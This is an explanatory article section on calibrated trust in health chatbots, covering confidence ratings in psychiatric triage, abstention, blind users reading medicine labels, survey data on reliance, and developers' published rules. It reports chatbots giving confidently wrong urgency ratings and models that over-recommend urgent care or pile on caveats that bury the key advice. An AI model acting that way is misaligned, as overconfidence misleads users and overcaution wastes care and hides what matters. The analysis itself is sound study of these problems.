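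Hedging helps users only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. In the psychiatric triage test, the chatbots had to rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated. Weilnhammer and colleagues call the ratings largely uninformative. A user who saw "high confidence" beside a recommendation to wait a day would have learned little about whether waiting was safe.

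A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the possibility that users then become less receptive to the advice they do get, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It then stops answering the 20 hardest, where it was right half the time, leaving 70 right answers out of 80. If users take the 20 to a nurse who is right 90% of the time, they end up with 88 right answers. But if the refusals also lead them to ignore a quarter of the chatbot's remaining advice and rely on their own judgement, which is right 40% of the time, the total falls to about 79. If they have no nurse and must rely on their own judgement for the 20, they get only 78 right even if they follow all the other advice.

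### Reading a medicine label without sight

For blind people, a chatbot may be the only convenient way to read printed safety information. Hanuschock and Silverman's 2026 report for the American Foundation for the Blind, *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities*, uses 2025 survey data on 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 93% used it to read text and 76% to identify details of objects, such as what was in a can. Just over half used it every day.

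Errors had hurt 21% of visually impaired users, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Another used AI to read tax forms and would have made serious mistakes without checking with a person.

The 21% is a share of people, not of labels. Someone who uses such a tool every day for a year and suffers from one error is part of the 21%, so the figure is compatible with a tool that is very reliable on each use. It is also compatible with most surveyed users' view that the descriptions were mostly or extremely accurate. Blind users probably suffer more from errors because they can't check the print and because they use the tools for more important things.

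The medicine error was harmless because the user had a tube of cream, so an instruction to chew tablets was obviously wrong. If the tool had read "take 1 tablet" as "take 4 tablets", nothing in the answer would have revealed the mistake. The user who reported the error now confirms such information with a person. This is a good check, but it takes that person's time and reveals what medicine the user takes. In the survey, 60% of all description users would rather use an AI tool than a human reader for sensitive material if the tool did not save or share images. Only 17% of disabled users would if it shared images with a technology company.

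Advice to "always check with a person" asks blind users to give up part of the tool's purpose, which is reading without help. They could ask a person only when an error would do the most harm, such as with the first dose of a new medicine. Photographing the label again or trying another app doesn't require another person, but it may repeat the error if glare or a curved tube caused it. Some pharmacies supply labels that a device can read aloud, which lets a blind patient check the app against a more independent source without a human reader.

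### What people believe and what they do

Surveys suggest that people act on chatbots' health information more readily than they vouch for its accuracy. In a Pew poll covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of users rated the information very or extremely accurate, compared with 65% for information from healthcare providers. But in Pew's June 2026 survey, 46% of people who used chatbots for health found the information very or extremely helpful. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, a third distrusted it and a third did neither.

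Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. In the Gallup poll, according to Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 14% had skipped a doctor's visit because of information from AI, but 22% believed that AI had helped them identify a problem sooner.

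None of these figures separates good decisions from bad ones. The 42% would include a person with a cold who reads that it will pass and sensibly stays at home. To count cases of overtrust, a survey would have to record what the chatbot recommended and what was wrong with the person. The figures do show that low stated trust doesn't stop people from relying on chatbots. Skitka's students likewise underestimated how reliable their flight aid was and still made errors by following it.

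Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,127 American adults about AI answers in general. It found that 78.5% had made a real decision based on an AI answer, while 17% always checked the answers. The company is a marketing firm, and few people would always check what a newspaper or a doctor tells them either.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used records of 9,830 conversations with Claude, so it did not rely on people's accounts of their own habits. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked outside the conversation, by running the program or asking a colleague. If they did not, a neatly formatted evacuation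 plan could get less scrutiny than a rough answer with the same mistake.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic accepts that people may rely on a source they can't check, as they do on a good doctor, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust. Anthropic also wants Claude to convey how confident it is without needless caveats, and to direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business that deploys Claude has given it other instructions.

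The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rank a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. If someone appears to be in imminent danger, the model should offer general safety advice and encourage them to get help immediately.

A rule about danger to life takes effect only when the model classifies a situation as life-threatening. ChatGPT Health's answers on the asthma case would not have broken such a rule, because the model had assessed the patient as not in immediate danger. By OpenAI's ranking, chatbots gave the worst kind of answer in all 23 psychiatric emergencies that they rated too low with high confidence. The companies' aims are sensible, but they are not evidence of how often a model achieves them.

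### More warnings, or better ones

A developer worried about missed emergencies could make a model recommend urgent care more often. In the 1,000 imagined conversations, moving from Claude Opus 4.7's results to GPT-5.4 Mini's would catch about three more urgent cases and send about 160 more people to urgent care unnecessarily, or roughly 60 for each extra case caught. That is worth it if missing an urgent case is more than 60 times as bad as a needless visit, as it clearly is for a stroke. But needless visits also crowd emergency departments, which delays care for other patients, including people who never used the chatbot.

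The calculation also assumes that people take both models equally seriously. Only about one in 15 of GPT-5.4 Mini's urgent referrals would be right, compared with one in seven of Claude Opus 4.7's. If the cry-wolf effect made people with real emergencies 15% less likely to follow GPT-5.4 Mini, the more cautious model, it would get no more of them to a doctor than Claude Opus 4.7.

Adding a caution to every answer is easier still, but probably achieves even less. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. The word "Verify" also appeared beside both in Skitka's study, and it had no effect on the students.

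Warnings can also hide the advice that matters. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy. The reply advised sitting down and sipping water, gave more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, listed common harmless causes, and only then asked the questions that would have narrowed down the cause. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person might well have stopped reading before the end.

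A chatbot can judge a case better if it asks a question before answering, just as a nurse can judge an alarm better by looking through the doorway before responding. A lower threshold for recommending care, by contrast, reduces missed cases only by increasing unnecessary care. Yet when a question was the right next step, the 11 models asked one only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%, but it also made most of the models more likely to recommend care that the patient did not need.

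Asking questions can also be risky. Users may close the chat before answering, or play down their symptoms until the chatbot gives the answer they want. Hua and colleagues therefore recommend giving the dizzy user a brief safety precaution along with the question. The warning would then have to be short enough to read at once, perhaps just the signs of a stroke and the number to call.
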